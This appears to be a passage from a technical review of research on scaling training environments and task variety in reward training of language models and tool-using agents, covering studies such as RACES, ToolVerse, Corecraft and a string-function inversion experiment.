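Li and colleagues conclude that variety drives generalization more than the quantity of data does, but a difference of 0.6 points is weak support for that. In a separate set of runs, they trained on the city-tour problem alone, and the average ranged from 51.5 to 52.9 depending only on the mix of easy and hard examples and their order. These changes affected the average more than going from three tasks to ten did. The best of these runs came within 0.7 points of the run on all ten tasks.

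Comparing variety with quantity would also have required varying the amount of data while keeping the tasks fixed. The results suggest that most of the benefit on distant benchmarks comes from doing any reward training at all. Training on ordinary mathematics problems, with none of the ten tasks, gave an average score of 53.9, slightly better than training on all ten together.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 10,000 solutions to the ten tasks, written by a larger model. This supervised training improved its performance on the tasks but cut its average on the general benchmarks from 50.4 to 38.4, while reward training raised it to 53.6. The difference may have as much to do with how far each method moved the weights as with its training objective, because the supervised run used a learning rate 25 times as high and the reward run included a penalty for drifting away from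 the original model. The supervised run also differs from instruction tuning on a broad collection, since training on ten closely related tasks does little to preserve a model's other abilities.

### Building new environments out of old ones

RLVE and Forge both treat each environment as a separate item when counting them. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (Xiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead combines environments, using a method called RACES. When the output of one environment has the same type as the input of another, a program can join the two. For example, sorting 9, 4, 7 gives 4, 7, 9. That list could then go into a second puzzle that alternately adds and subtracts its numbers, giving 4 − 7 + 9 = 6. The result can feed a third puzzle, and so on. Since every step is an ordinary program, the computer can still check the answer.

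RACES turns these chains into four kinds of problem:

- **Sequential:** the model carries out the steps in order and reports every intermediate result. Its reward is the share of steps it gets right before the first mistake.
- **Parallel:** the model solves several unconnected puzzles in one response.
- **Sort:** the model sees the starting value, the final value and the steps in a jumbled order, and must put the steps in an order that works.
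- **Select:** the list also includes steps that don't belong, and the model must choose the right ones.

Xiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 50 or 300 original environments, separately or in combination. They left out the Select problems, which were too hard for a model this size. The table gives average scores on tests of coding, puzzles, long documents, following instructions and competition mathematics. The model averaged 49.2 before training.

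| Original environments | Trained separately | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.2 | 50.8 |
| 300 | 50.4 | 51.9 |

Training on combinations of 50 environments did at least as well as training on 300 separate ones. The advantage was larger with a 14-billion-parameter model, which started at 48.2 and reached 50.2 with the combinations and 48.8 with the separate environments.

The column for separate training directly measures how adding environments affects scores on distant benchmarks, and the effect is tiny. Going from 50 environments to 300, about 2.6 doublings, added 0.2 points, or less than 0.1 per doubling. Forge's step from three tasks to ten added about 0.3 points per doubling. The instruction-tuning curves rose by two or three points per doubling over much of their range, but they come from different tests and much weaker starting models, so the comparison doesn't show that rewards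 make variety less useful. Still, the small gains on distant benchmarks mean that RLVE's steady improvement on held-out puzzles gives little indication of how fast scores elsewhere will rise.

Separate training may also have stalled because the problems became too easy. Its rewards rose quickly and stayed higher than those of combined training, while the benchmark average soon peaked at around 50.5. Adaptive difficulty is meant to prevent this, so 300 separate environments that got harder as the model improved might have done better.

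The two kinds of training used the same number of problems, but a combined problem contains several puzzles (two to six for the sequential and parallel problems in these runs). The model therefore got more practice from each combined problem, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that these problems lead to longer responses. At least part of the advantage may come from extra work rather than variety.

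The kind of question seems to matter too. With all 300 environments but only sequential problems, the average stayed between 50.7 and 51.2 regardless of chain length. Mixing sequential, parallel and sorting problems raised it to 51.9. Longpre and colleagues found something similar in instruction tuning, where reversing existing tasks helped more than adding many new ones. In RACES, asking for the order of the steps instead of the result likewise makes the model work backwards through puzzles it otherwise only solves forwards.

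## Tool-using agents: from 85 environments to Qwen3.5

A puzzle in RLVE ends with one written answer, but an agent that uses software tools acts over many steps, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. To rebook a flight, it may have to find the booking, look up the fare rules, search for seats and ask the customer which one to take, and an early mistake can make all the later steps fail. Environments for such agents can also differ in more ways than puzzles, since the tools, the data and the response to a wrong move may all change.

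### Adding tool environments

*EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds these environments automatically. One language-model agent searches the web for real services and outlines their tools, a second writes the database and code, and a third tests the result and sends back error reports. The program produced 85 environments with 842 tools, in areas such as travel, finance and office work. It also generated conversations in which a simulated user leaves out some details, as people do. For example, booking a hotel may require an internal ID number that no customer would know, so the agent has to search for the hotel first.

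The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes in two stages, first on 1,622 conversations with worked solutions, then with rewards on 953 more. The main test was the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), where a model carries out a series of user requests by calling the right functions, sometimes with a function or a detail missing.

To see whether the number of environments mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the procedure with random subsets of 50 and 75 environments. At every model size, the BFCL score rose with each addition, but by less from 75 to 85 than from 50 to 75. They call this diminishing returns and suggest that the later environments may overlap with earlier ones. But the last step adds only 10 environments, while the one before it adds 25. These steps are 0.18 and 0.58 of a doubling, so even if the score rose by the same amount with every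 doubling, it would gain less than a third as much in the last step. The range from 50 to 85 is less than one doubling, which is too short to show whether the gains are levelling off.

The curve also gives one score for both stages of training together. With all 85 environments, Xu and colleagues do report the stages separately:

| Model size | Before training | Supervised only | Supervised, then rewards | Rewards only |
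|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 16.8 | 23.3 | 28.4 | 18.3 |
| 4 billion | 33.5 | 44.3 | 48.5 | 41.4 |
| 8 billion | 41.3 | 46.5 | 49.0 | 44.4 |

The supervised stage produced 56% to 72% of the total gain, so the benefit of extra environments could have come mainly from more varied worked solutions, much as in instruction tuning. Starting with supervised training may not help everywhere. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that a supervised warm-up undermined generalization to domains missing from the warm-up data.

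Zhou, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolVerse*, provide a curve for reward training without a supervised stage. They turned descriptions of real tools into 422 working environments and trained Qwen3-8B on increasingly large sets of them. Besides BFCL, they used τ²-Bench, in which the agent handles customer-service conversations for an airline, a shop and a telecom company:

| Training environments | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-Bench |
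|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| 100 | 35.0 | 27.3 |
| 200 | 35.8 | 27.6 |
| 300 | 36.0 | 32.1 |
| 422 | 37.5 | 32.4 |

On BFCL, the first 100 environments added six points, and the next 322, about two doublings of the total, added 2.5. On τ²-Bench, the first 200 environments made no difference, the next 100 added 4.5 points, and the rest made hardly any difference. The third hundred may have included environments similar to the test, or the jump may be partly luck.

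Zhou and colleagues conclude that variety matters, rather than extra practice in the same environments. Their design does not show this, because adding environments also added tasks (about seven per environment on average), and they did not train on more tasks from the first 100 environments for comparison. Replacing their method of assigning credit to individual turns with a standard one also lowered the BFCL score by 2.3 points, almost as much as cutting the number of environments from 422 to 100.

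ToolVerse and EnvFactory both rewarded the model at least partly for matching a reference solution, so their rewards retain some of the imitation found in supervised training. In ToolVerse, the model earned a point for a turn only if its tool calls included all those in the reference, so reaching the same result with different calls could earn nothing. EnvFactory combined a similar comparison with a check of the database's final state. When Xu and colleagues used only that check, the scores were worse.

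*Agent-World* (2026) follows the trend to nearly 2,000 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5%. The gains were large from 10 to 100 environments and from 100 to 500, then smaller. Even if the whole increase came after the first ten environments, it is about 2.6 points per doubling, similar to the instruction-tuning curves of 2022. But the web search score alone rose by 40 points, which accounts for about half of the average gain.

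### Skills that stay in one environment

Training in a single environment already provides some transfer, and the curves start from that level. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured this transfer by training agents with rewards in one environment and testing them in four others. The five environments are an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a text version of Minecraft (TextCraft), household chores (AlfWorld) and a simple grid world (BabyAI).

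Within an environment, the agents generalized very well. After training on only the easier WebShop tasks, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters went from 17.4 to 77.5 on the harder ones. Across environments, the results were much weaker and less predictable. The table gives the same model's change in score, in points:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
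| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| AlfWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The average gain was 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points elsewhere. A 3-billion-parameter model also gained only 3.3 points elsewhere.

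The largest gain and the largest loss both have plausible explanations. Before training, the model tended to paste a whole shopping request into the shop's search bar. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the key details and pick out what mattered from long results, which also helps in a shop. The loss came from training on BabyAI, which lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, a task-specific heuristic, and then failed to choose valid actions in environments that worked differently.

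Training on a second environment did not reliably help. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. The order also mattered, since training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score almost 16 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues also trained an agent on all five environments at once. It did well in all five, but no environment was left for a held-out test. Their results are therefore evidence about generalization from one or two environments, roughly the stage at which Barnett and colleagues place current RL, and not from a hundred.

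### Corecraft: a thousand tasks in one environment

A much more detailed environment produced broader gains. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, trained an agent to do customer support for a fictional seller of computer parts. Their employer, Surge AI, built the environment, which contains over 2,500 connected records, such as orders, warranties and compatibility rules, and 23 tools for reading and changing them. Some of the difficulties also occur in real offices. For example, a search returns at most ten results, with no warning when there are more, so an agent asked for all of November's orders has to notice that it got exactly ten and search again.

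Experts wrote the tasks, each with a checklist of facts that the final response should get right. A language model judged the response, and the reward was the share of the checklist it satisfied. GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters, went through 1,000 tasks once:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out Corecraft tasks | 25.4 | 36.8 |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0 | 95.5 |
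| τ²-Bench, retail | 68.7 | 76.1 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8 | 25.6 |

The retail test is also customer service for a shop, so the gain there came on tasks fairly similar to those in training. Toolathlon is a better test of transfer because its 108 tasks involve 32 applications and include grading coursework and managing computer clusters. After training, the model solved 19 of them in all three of its runs, up from 10.

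It also took more turns per task, 33 instead of 28. Mehta and colleagues take this as a sign of more thorough work. If so, the model may have learned to check its work and keep going, which almost any long task would teach. They attribute the transfer to varied tasks, expert checklists and realistic work, but leave removing these features one at a time to future research. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* gives a reason to doubt that realism is essential. In its experiments, training on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban helped more with a science environment than training on the more realistic AlfWorld did. How much information the environment presented and how much planning it required mattered most. Corecraft is realistic but also has plenty of both, so its results don't favour either explanation.

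Corecraft shows how much variety a single environment can hold. Its tasks include looking up an order, deciding whether a customer qualifies for a refund, writing an email, and repairing an incompatible computer build in the right sequence. RLVE would probably count these as several environments. Counted as one, Corecraft ranks level with the single environment used for Xi and colleagues' BabyAI agent, although it offers far more to learn. It has 23 tools, against EnvFactory's 842, but the gap is smaller for training examples, with 1,000 tasks in Corecraft and 2,575 conversations in EnvFactory.

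So the Corecraft result is consistent with the claim that variety helps, and it suggests that much of the useful variety can come from inside an environment. But the models are too different to compare directly. GLM 4.6 is about fifty times the size of Xi and colleagues' larger model, and its better transfer may be due as much to its pretraining as to Corecraft.

### Three meanings of "environment scaling"

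*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* offers a way to sort these cases. Its writers, Zhang and colleagues, define an environment as a set of executable rules: which actions are available, how they change the world, what the agent observes, and what feedback it gets. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting situation and a check for success. A trajectory is the record of one attempt. People use "environment scaling" for adding any of the three, but Zhang and colleagues reserve it for the first:

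| What grows | What stays the same | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | The rules and, largely, the tasks | More attempts at each task |
| Tasks | The rules | Corecraft's 1,000 tasks; harder orders in WebShop |
| Environments | Neither | EnvFactory, ToolVerse, Agent-World |

AgentScaler also belongs in the last row. In *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, Fang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained it in automatically built simulations, first for general agent skills and then for particular domains. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) is harder to place. It keeps each task's core objective but repeatedly transforms the environment to make the task longer and more demanding. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, this counts as environment scaling only if the transformations change the rules and create a new environment that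 agents can reuse.

Zhang and colleagues also define when two environments differ from the agent's point of view. Let $z_{1:H}$ be the observations, actions and feedback over $H$ steps. The distance between environments $E$ and $E'$ is

$$d(E,E') = \sup_{\pi\in\Pi} D\big(P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E),\,P(z_{1:H}\mid\pi,E')\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and $\sup$ picks out the policy in a chosen set $\Pi$ that best reveals the difference. If the distance is zero, no policy in the set can tell the environments apart, however different their code. This rules out some false variety, but a positive distance doesn't guarantee that the difference is worth learning from. Two shops whose menus have different wording would pass the test.

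The definitions also change how some earlier results look. The many games in the first XLand experiments count as tasks, because the physics and controls never changed. AdA's hidden rules about which objects react with each other changed how the world responded, which is closer to adding environments. RLVE's puzzles are a borderline case, because each has its own verifier but the model acts in the same way in all of them.

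In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) trained 849 models at Apple to compare different kinds of variety in training. They generated 64 apps, such as shops and fitness trackers, each with its own database and typically over a hundred functions. For each total number of tasks, they varied how many apps the tasks were spread over. For a 9-billion-parameter model, eight apps worked best with totals of 64 to 512 tasks, apparently because with so few tasks it was better to learn a few sets of tools properly. From 4,096 tasks upward, 64 apps were clearly best.

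They summarize the results in a formula for the score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A\log_2(A\cdot S\cdot D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T\log_2 T\big)^{\nu}.$$

Here $A$ is the number of apps, $T$ the number of tasks per app, $S$ the number of starting databases per task, and $D$ the amount of data in each database, including irrelevant records. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. The first factor sets a ceiling, and the second describes how close the model gets to it as the number of tasks per app grows. For the largest runs, which the researchers left out when fitting the formula, it was off by 0.03 on average, while a formula based only on the total number of tasks was off by 0.17.

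This is strong evidence that the make-up of the training set matters as well as its size, but weaker evidence that new rules in particular matter. By Zhang and colleagues' definitions, a new starting database is only a new task. Yet the formula multiplies $A$, $S$ and $D$ together, so doubling the number of starting databases raises the predicted ceiling exactly as much as doubling the number of apps.

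Szot and colleagues used only supervised training on a stronger model's successful attempts, because reward training in every setting would have taken too much compute. The most careful measurement of the effect of training variety on tool-using agents is therefore closer to instruction tuning than to reward training.

Although every training task used a single app, their 9-billion-parameter model also improved from 26% to 77% on a difficult test whose tasks combine information from several apps. *ToolSpace* (2026) reports weaker results for earlier methods. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on collections of separate environments, scored below 10 on four long tests that require work across environments. The paper concludes that such training teaches the form of a tool call but not how to combine tools. Both results could be right, since the training sets and tests differ, but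 the conclusion is too broad if applied to all training on separate environments.

In training with rewards, a smaller set of environments can work better than a larger one. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) filtered an existing collection of command-line environments for quality and trained on the roughly 30% that remained. The gains were 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another than those of the original models, which were trained on the full collection. The training set-up was nearly the same, with a few changes to save resources. *WEFT* (2026) similarly concludes that better tool use depends on the whole training system, including stable sampling and precise credit for individual steps, not just on adding environments.

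### Qwen3.5 and its average rank

The best-known claim about environment scaling in a released model is in *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's February 2026 announcement of a 397-billion-parameter model. It credits most of the post-training gains over the Qwen3 series to scaling "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". The small experiments are meant to inform this kind of training, which few research groups could afford at that scale.

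A chart shows the resulting improvement in general agent skills. The developers ranked the model against others on each of five benchmarks (BFCL-V4, VITA-Bench, DeepPlanning, Tool Decathlon and MCP-Mark) and averaged the ranks, not the scores. Tool Decathlon is the full name of Toolathlon, the test used for Corecraft.

Ranks can hide the size of a gain. The announcement also lists scores for six models, including Qwen3.5 and the earlier Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Ranking those six gives:

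| Benchmark | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Qwen3.5 | Gain in points | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | 67.7 | 72.9 | 5.2 | 5th to 2nd |
| VITA-Bench | 40.9 | 49.7 | 8.8 | 5th to 3rd |
| DeepPlanning | 28.7 | 34.3 | 5.6 | 4th to 2nd |
| Tool Decathlon | 18.8 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 6th to 3rd |
| MCP-Mark | 33.5 | 46.1 | 12.6 | 5th to 3rd |

A gain of 5.2 points on BFCL-V4 and a gain of 19.5 points on Tool Decathlon each move the model up three places. Average rank also depends on which other models are in the comparison and how close their scores are. We can't use it to calculate the gain per doubling of environments or to tell whether the gains were slowing down.

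Scores rose by ten points on average, but the two generations differ in much more than their environments. Qwen3.5 has a new architecture, and its developers pretrained it on more data with stricter filtering. Before any post-training, it scored 43.3 on a software-repair test where an earlier Qwen3 base model scored 31.8. A stronger base model may also improve more from the same reward training. Alibaba Cloud could still be right about the post-training gains, but comparing finished models can't establish that.

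The reward training also changed in several ways at once. The developers increased the number of tasks and environments and deliberately made the environments harder. They say they avoided optimizing for specific metrics, but they don't describe how closely the training environments resembled the five benchmarks. The text of the announcement doesn't give the number of environments either. In the model card for a smaller version, Qwen refers to "million-agent environments", and the announcement describes infrastructure that can handle millions of agent set-ups and environments. It's unclear from either description how many different sets of rules the model trained on.

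The announcement promised further scaling results in a technical report, but that report does not seem to have appeared. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate model in the family. In September 2026, *CompoWorld* (2026) cited only blog posts for Qwen3.5 and two later releases, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8-Max. The claim about environments therefore still rests on the original announcement.

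*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to simulate environments, is the closest thing to newer evidence from the Qwen project. An agent trained with rewards in 4,000 of these simulated environments gained 4.3 points on one agent benchmark and 7.1 on another. These results show that a large set of simulated environments can help, but not how much of the gain depends on having 4,000 rather than 400. In a separate comparison on search tasks, an agent trained with a simulated search engine scored 50.3%, while one trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%. The simulated engine could make the task harder by adding misleading snippets to the results, which the live engine seldom returned.

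## Inverting string functions: when extra tasks help and when they do not

The experiments with tool-using agents mostly varied how many environments a model trained on, not which ones. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, compared two ways of doubling the number of functions in a training set. Adding one kind of function raised the score on the hardest test about fourfold, while adding the same number of another kind gave no improvement.

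### Finding the inputs of a function

The model is given the code of a short function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and has to find inputs that produce that output without running the code. For example, a function that reverses a string and adds 1 to every digit, with 9 wrapping round to 0, turns 358 into 964. Subtracting 1 from each digit and reversing the result recovers 358, the only input that gives 964. A function like this, in which every output comes from exactly one input, is bijective.

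Another function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, ignoring the sign, and compares the last digit with the first. It turns 20 into 22, because both differences are 2. The strings 31, 42 and 13 other two-digit strings also give 22. This function is non-bijective, so a problem can require finding several inputs that give the same output.

The task reverses the experiment in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, where Yuan, Chen and colleagues provide evidence that rewards can teach a model new skills by getting it to combine old ones. A model has more choice of method when finding an input that gives a known output than when computing the output, so Pang and Wang could see which method it used.

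They wrote 24 non-bijective functions, used 18 for training and held out six. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards on problems that had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two inputs each. A verifier ran the function on every answer. If a problem asks for $k$ inputs and the model submits $m$, of which $c$ are correct and different, the accuracy is

$$\frac{\min(c,k)}{\max(k,m)}.$$

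A model that submits ten guesses to get two right therefore scores only 0.2.

The in-distribution test used the six held-out functions, with the same output lengths and number of answers as in training. These functions closely resemble the training ones. For example, one held-out function takes the difference between neighbouring digits, and the training set includes their average and their capped sum. There were also four harder tests. One asked for three to six inputs as answers, another used outputs of six to ten digits, a third combined these two changes, and the fourth used six new functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

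### From derivation to guessing

In one problem from the length-change test, the model must find three inputs that produce the output 424331344. The function adds the first and last digits of the input and replaces the first digit with the remainder after dividing the sum by 5. It then replaces each digit in between with its own remainder after division by 5 and drops the last digit. A model can get one answer, 4243313440, by setting the first digit to 4 and the last to 0 and copying the last eight digits of the output between them. Changing the two end digits to 3 and 1 gives another answer.

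The model chooses some digits freely and calculates the rest, which Pang and Wang call derivation. In enumeration, it guesses whole strings and checks each one. Only about one in two million ten-digit strings solves this problem, so enumeration is impractical. It can work quite well on short problems; for example, 16 of the 100 two-digit strings give 22.

A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, labelled each response by whether it used derivation. The model trained only on non-bijective functions, which Pang and Wang call Mono, got about 90% of in-distribution problems right and used derivation 85% of the time. It still scored above 80% when it had to find more answers. On the other three tests, it used derivation less than half the time. On the length-change test, it used derivation 48% of the time and got 6% of problems right. In most of its failures, the model kept trying strings until it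 ran out of tokens.

Pang and Wang call this reasoning-strategy collapse. In CoinRun, the agents kept their skills but pursued the wrong goal, whereas Mono still has the right goal but often stops using the method that worked. This also isn't reward hacking, because derivation is what the training problems were meant to teach. However, the length-change test changed more than the functions. The example above has a longer output than any training problem and requires an extra answer, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the new functions.

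### Bijective functions and more of the same

Pang and Wang trained another model, Mixed, on equal parts non-bijective and bijective problems, with 18 functions of each kind. Bijective problems have only one answer, so they are less like the tests than the original training problems are. Both models scored 91 to 92% in distribution. On the length-change test, Mixed did much better, and two further pairs of runs with new random seeds and newly sampled data gave similar results:

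| Run | Accuracy, Mono | Accuracy, Mixed | Derivation, Mono | Derivation, Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 6.0% | 25.2% | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Repeat 1 | 5.7% | 21.6% | 46.0% | 95.1% |
| Repeat 2 | 4.1% | 18.3% | 50.8% | 93.2% |

Using derivation more often can't explain the whole gain. Even if all of Mono's accuracy in the main run came from responses that used derivation, those responses would average only 12.5%, and raising their share to 91.6% would bring overall accuracy to about 11%. Mixed reached 25%, so it must also have been better at carrying out derivations, or at using them on the problems where derivation works. Mixed still missed about three quarters of the score, although it nearly always chose the right method.

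Mixed had trained on twice as many functions as Mono, so the extra variety alone might have helped. To test this, Pang and Wang gave Mono more non-bijective functions until it had as many as Mixed, but accuracy did not improve. They think the new functions diluted the training signal from the original ones, and conclude that greater diversity does not explain Mixed's advantage.

The control is convincing about the number of functions but less so about their diversity. At least six of the 18 added functions only add a constant to the result of an original training function, such as the average of neighbouring digits plus 1. The bijective functions were a new kind of problem, so Mixed's training set was more varied in a way that the number of functions does not reflect. Zhang and colleagues' string-rewriting networks likewise needed several families of rules as well as many rules.

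Difficulty is also an unlikely explanation. Mixed learned a little more slowly at first, but its training reward soon caught up. The bijective problems are harder only for a model that guesses, since undoing a bijective function takes a fixed sequence of steps, while undoing a non-bijective one can branch at every ambiguous digit.

Pang and Wang tried other proportions. The more bijective problems they included, the more often the model used derivation, but accuracy was highest with equal numbers of bijective and non-bijective problems. They examined 128 problems on which the models trained on different mixtures disagreed. The model trained on three bijective problems to every non-bijective one made execution errors on 32.8% of these problems, compared with 24.2% for the equal mixture. Sometimes it derived the first few digits correctly, wrote that it would find the others the same way, and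 then gave wrong answers. On 11.7% of the problems it gave too few answers, probably because it had less practice at finding several.

### Information gained per step

Why would problems with one answer encourage derivation? Pang and Wang start from how much information it takes to solve a problem. If $|\mathcal{Y}|$ strings are possible and $|\mathcal{Y}^{*}|$ of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

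$$D = \log_2 \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{|\mathcal{Y}^{*}|}$$

bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Finding an input for 22 takes 2.6 bits, a bijective problem with two digits takes 6.6, and the ten-digit problem takes about 21. A model that gains at most $\log_2 b$ bits per step needs at least $D/\log_2 b$ steps. Rejecting a single ten-digit string gains almost nothing, while working out one of the middle digits in that problem gains 2.3 bits, because only two of the ten possible values are right.

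They then connect this to the reward, which arrives only after the final answer. Let $p(s_t)$ be the model's chance of eventually succeeding, given the prompt and the text $s_t$ it has written so far. The next token, $a_t$, changes this chance by $\Delta p_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Delta p_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

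On average, then, training reinforces each token according to how much it raised the chance of success. The algorithm Pang and Wang used gives every token in a response the same credit, but they show that this still holds, up to a scaling factor for each problem, if the algorithm compares many attempts. A derivation step usually raises the chance of success, while a random guess usually doesn't. The contrast is sharper on a bijective problem, because only one string is correct and guessing almost never succeeds.

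The account fits the training results, but the formula holds for outcome rewards in general, and $\Delta p_t$ refers to the training problems. It does not explain why a model that has learned derivation stops using it on unfamiliar problems. Pang and Wang tested the idea more directly in two further experiments. In one, they cut the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, leaving less room for guessing. In the other, they ruled out certain digits at certain positions. Both changes made the model use derivation more, as predicted. Accuracy improved less consistently, and Mixed was still the best model overall.

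Pang and Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether a response would use derivation or enumeration. It did better than chance for Mono before the model had written any reasoning, but for Mixed only after the model had begun to analyse the function. They suggest that Mono's method may be set in advance. By that point, however, Mono has already processed the whole problem, including the length of the output and the number of answers required. The comparison controls for the function and the test set, but these details can still vary within a test set, so its method may depend on them.

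### One model and one kind of problem

The main results come from a single model, which Pang and Wang picked because the task was at the edge of its ability. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% in distribution after training, too low to study how a learned method transfers. The task was too easy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 97.8% after just 20 updates. The choice was well-founded, but it leaves open whether a stronger model would collapse at all. Testing the trained Qwen3 model on the length-change functions would take little compute and help answer this.

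How much trouble longer outputs and extra answers cause also depends on the functions. With a different set of non-bijective functions, they caused much less than before, and Mixed again beat Mono, most clearly on the length-change test.

Errors by the language-model judge matter less. It agreed with Pang and Wang's own labels on 96 of 100 sampled responses, and a few mistakes could not produce a gap between 48% and 92%. Having only two labels is a bigger limitation. A response counts as derivation even if it derives most digits and guesses the rest, or sets up the right equations and solves them badly.

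On six mathematics benchmarks that neither model had trained for, Mixed averaged 39.8%, Mono 35.9% and the original model 35.1%. Mixed's lead is weak evidence of transfer to quite different work, because three of the benchmarks are contests with only 30 or 40 problems, and seven extra correct answers on them account for nearly nine tenths of its lead over Mono. On MATH500, the largest of the benchmarks Pang and Wang discuss in detail, Mono did slightly better.

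Other studies of reward training find similar limits when a problem needs a new method. In *OMEGA* (2025), trained models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for models that write simulation programs, which solved 60 to 70% of some unseen combinations of familiar features, up from almost none, perhaps because code for separate features is easy to join. But these models stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for the combinations. These results suggest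 choosing training tasks for the methods they require, as with the bijective functions.

A model may need few inversion problems in reward training if it already knows the methods for solving them. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues cut inversion problems to a tenth of the reward-training problems, the model they had trained on both forward and backward solutions still got almost everything right.

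### When training on one task lowers other scores

Mono failed to carry a method over to new problems. Training can also make a model worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call negative transfer. Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Warm Up Before You Train*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with rewards on just 50 programming problems or 100 problems from another subject. The table gives accuracy in percent on mathematics (MATH), programming (HumanEval+) and a broad set of exam questions (MMLU-Pro):

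| Trained on | MATH | HumanEval+ | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 43.8 | 32.5 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics | 57.8 | 25.7 | 28.8 |
| Programming | 30.0 | 56.8 | 27.4 |
| Physics | 46.8 | 38.4 | 36.0 |
| History | 35.3 | 37.1 | 35.3 |

Training on programming lowered the model's mathematics score by almost 14 points, and training on history lowered it by 8.5. Training on physics raised every score. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that physics does less damage because it mixes reasoning with factual recall, and that narrow training teaches narrow heuristics. After training on programming, the model's answers to mathematics problems were less than half as long as before, so some of the loss may come from a habit of answering briefly rather than from lost knowledge.

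The "warm-up" in the title is supervised training on worked solutions to logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. It raised the model's scores on all three tests before any training with rewards. It also reduced the harm that training on programming did to mathematics, where the warmed-up model lost only 1.4 points. But after training on mathematics, the warmed-up model's programming score fell from 47.8 to 31.1, a larger drop than without the warm-up. This erased the warm-up's gain in programming, but the loss looks negligible in the paper because Shrestha and colleagues measure it from the original model's 32.5.

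Training on a single domain doesn't always cause negative transfer. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14 million supervised examples, then with rewards on one of five domains: mathematics, coding, science, following instructions or tool use. Of the 36 scores on tests outside the training domain, 33 rose and the other three fell by less than a point each. The broad supervised stage may have made the model more robust, and each domain also had at least 10,000 problems, compared with 50 or 100 in Shrestha and colleagues' work. Tool-use scores, however, barely changed after training on the other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds that the benefit to other domains varies sharply with the training domain, and proposes taking this into account when choosing what to train on next.

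### Mixing tasks in Vero

In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied negative transfer on a larger scale, in models that answer questions about images. They collected 600,000 problems from 59 datasets in six categories: charts and text; science and mathematics; space and action; knowledge and recognition; locating and counting objects; and captioning and following instructions. They trained a separate model on 100,000 problems from each category, and one more on 100,000 drawn from all six.

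Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on any single category other than captioning lowered its captioning score by 15.8 to 35.5 points. Training only on captioning lowered all the other scores by 2.1 to 7.7 points. A few categories did help each other. For example, training on space and action added 3.5 points in science and mathematics. Training on the mixture raised every category's score, by 0.3 to 4.2 points. A newer starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, showed the same pattern. Since the mixture was no larger than the single-category sets, extra training can't explain the difference.

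This is strong evidence that mixing prevents harm, but the mixture included every category in the test. We would expect a model that trains on captioning not to get worse at it. Testing whether variety also helps with new kinds of task requires leaving a category out of training. Sarch and colleagues did this twice, with very different results.

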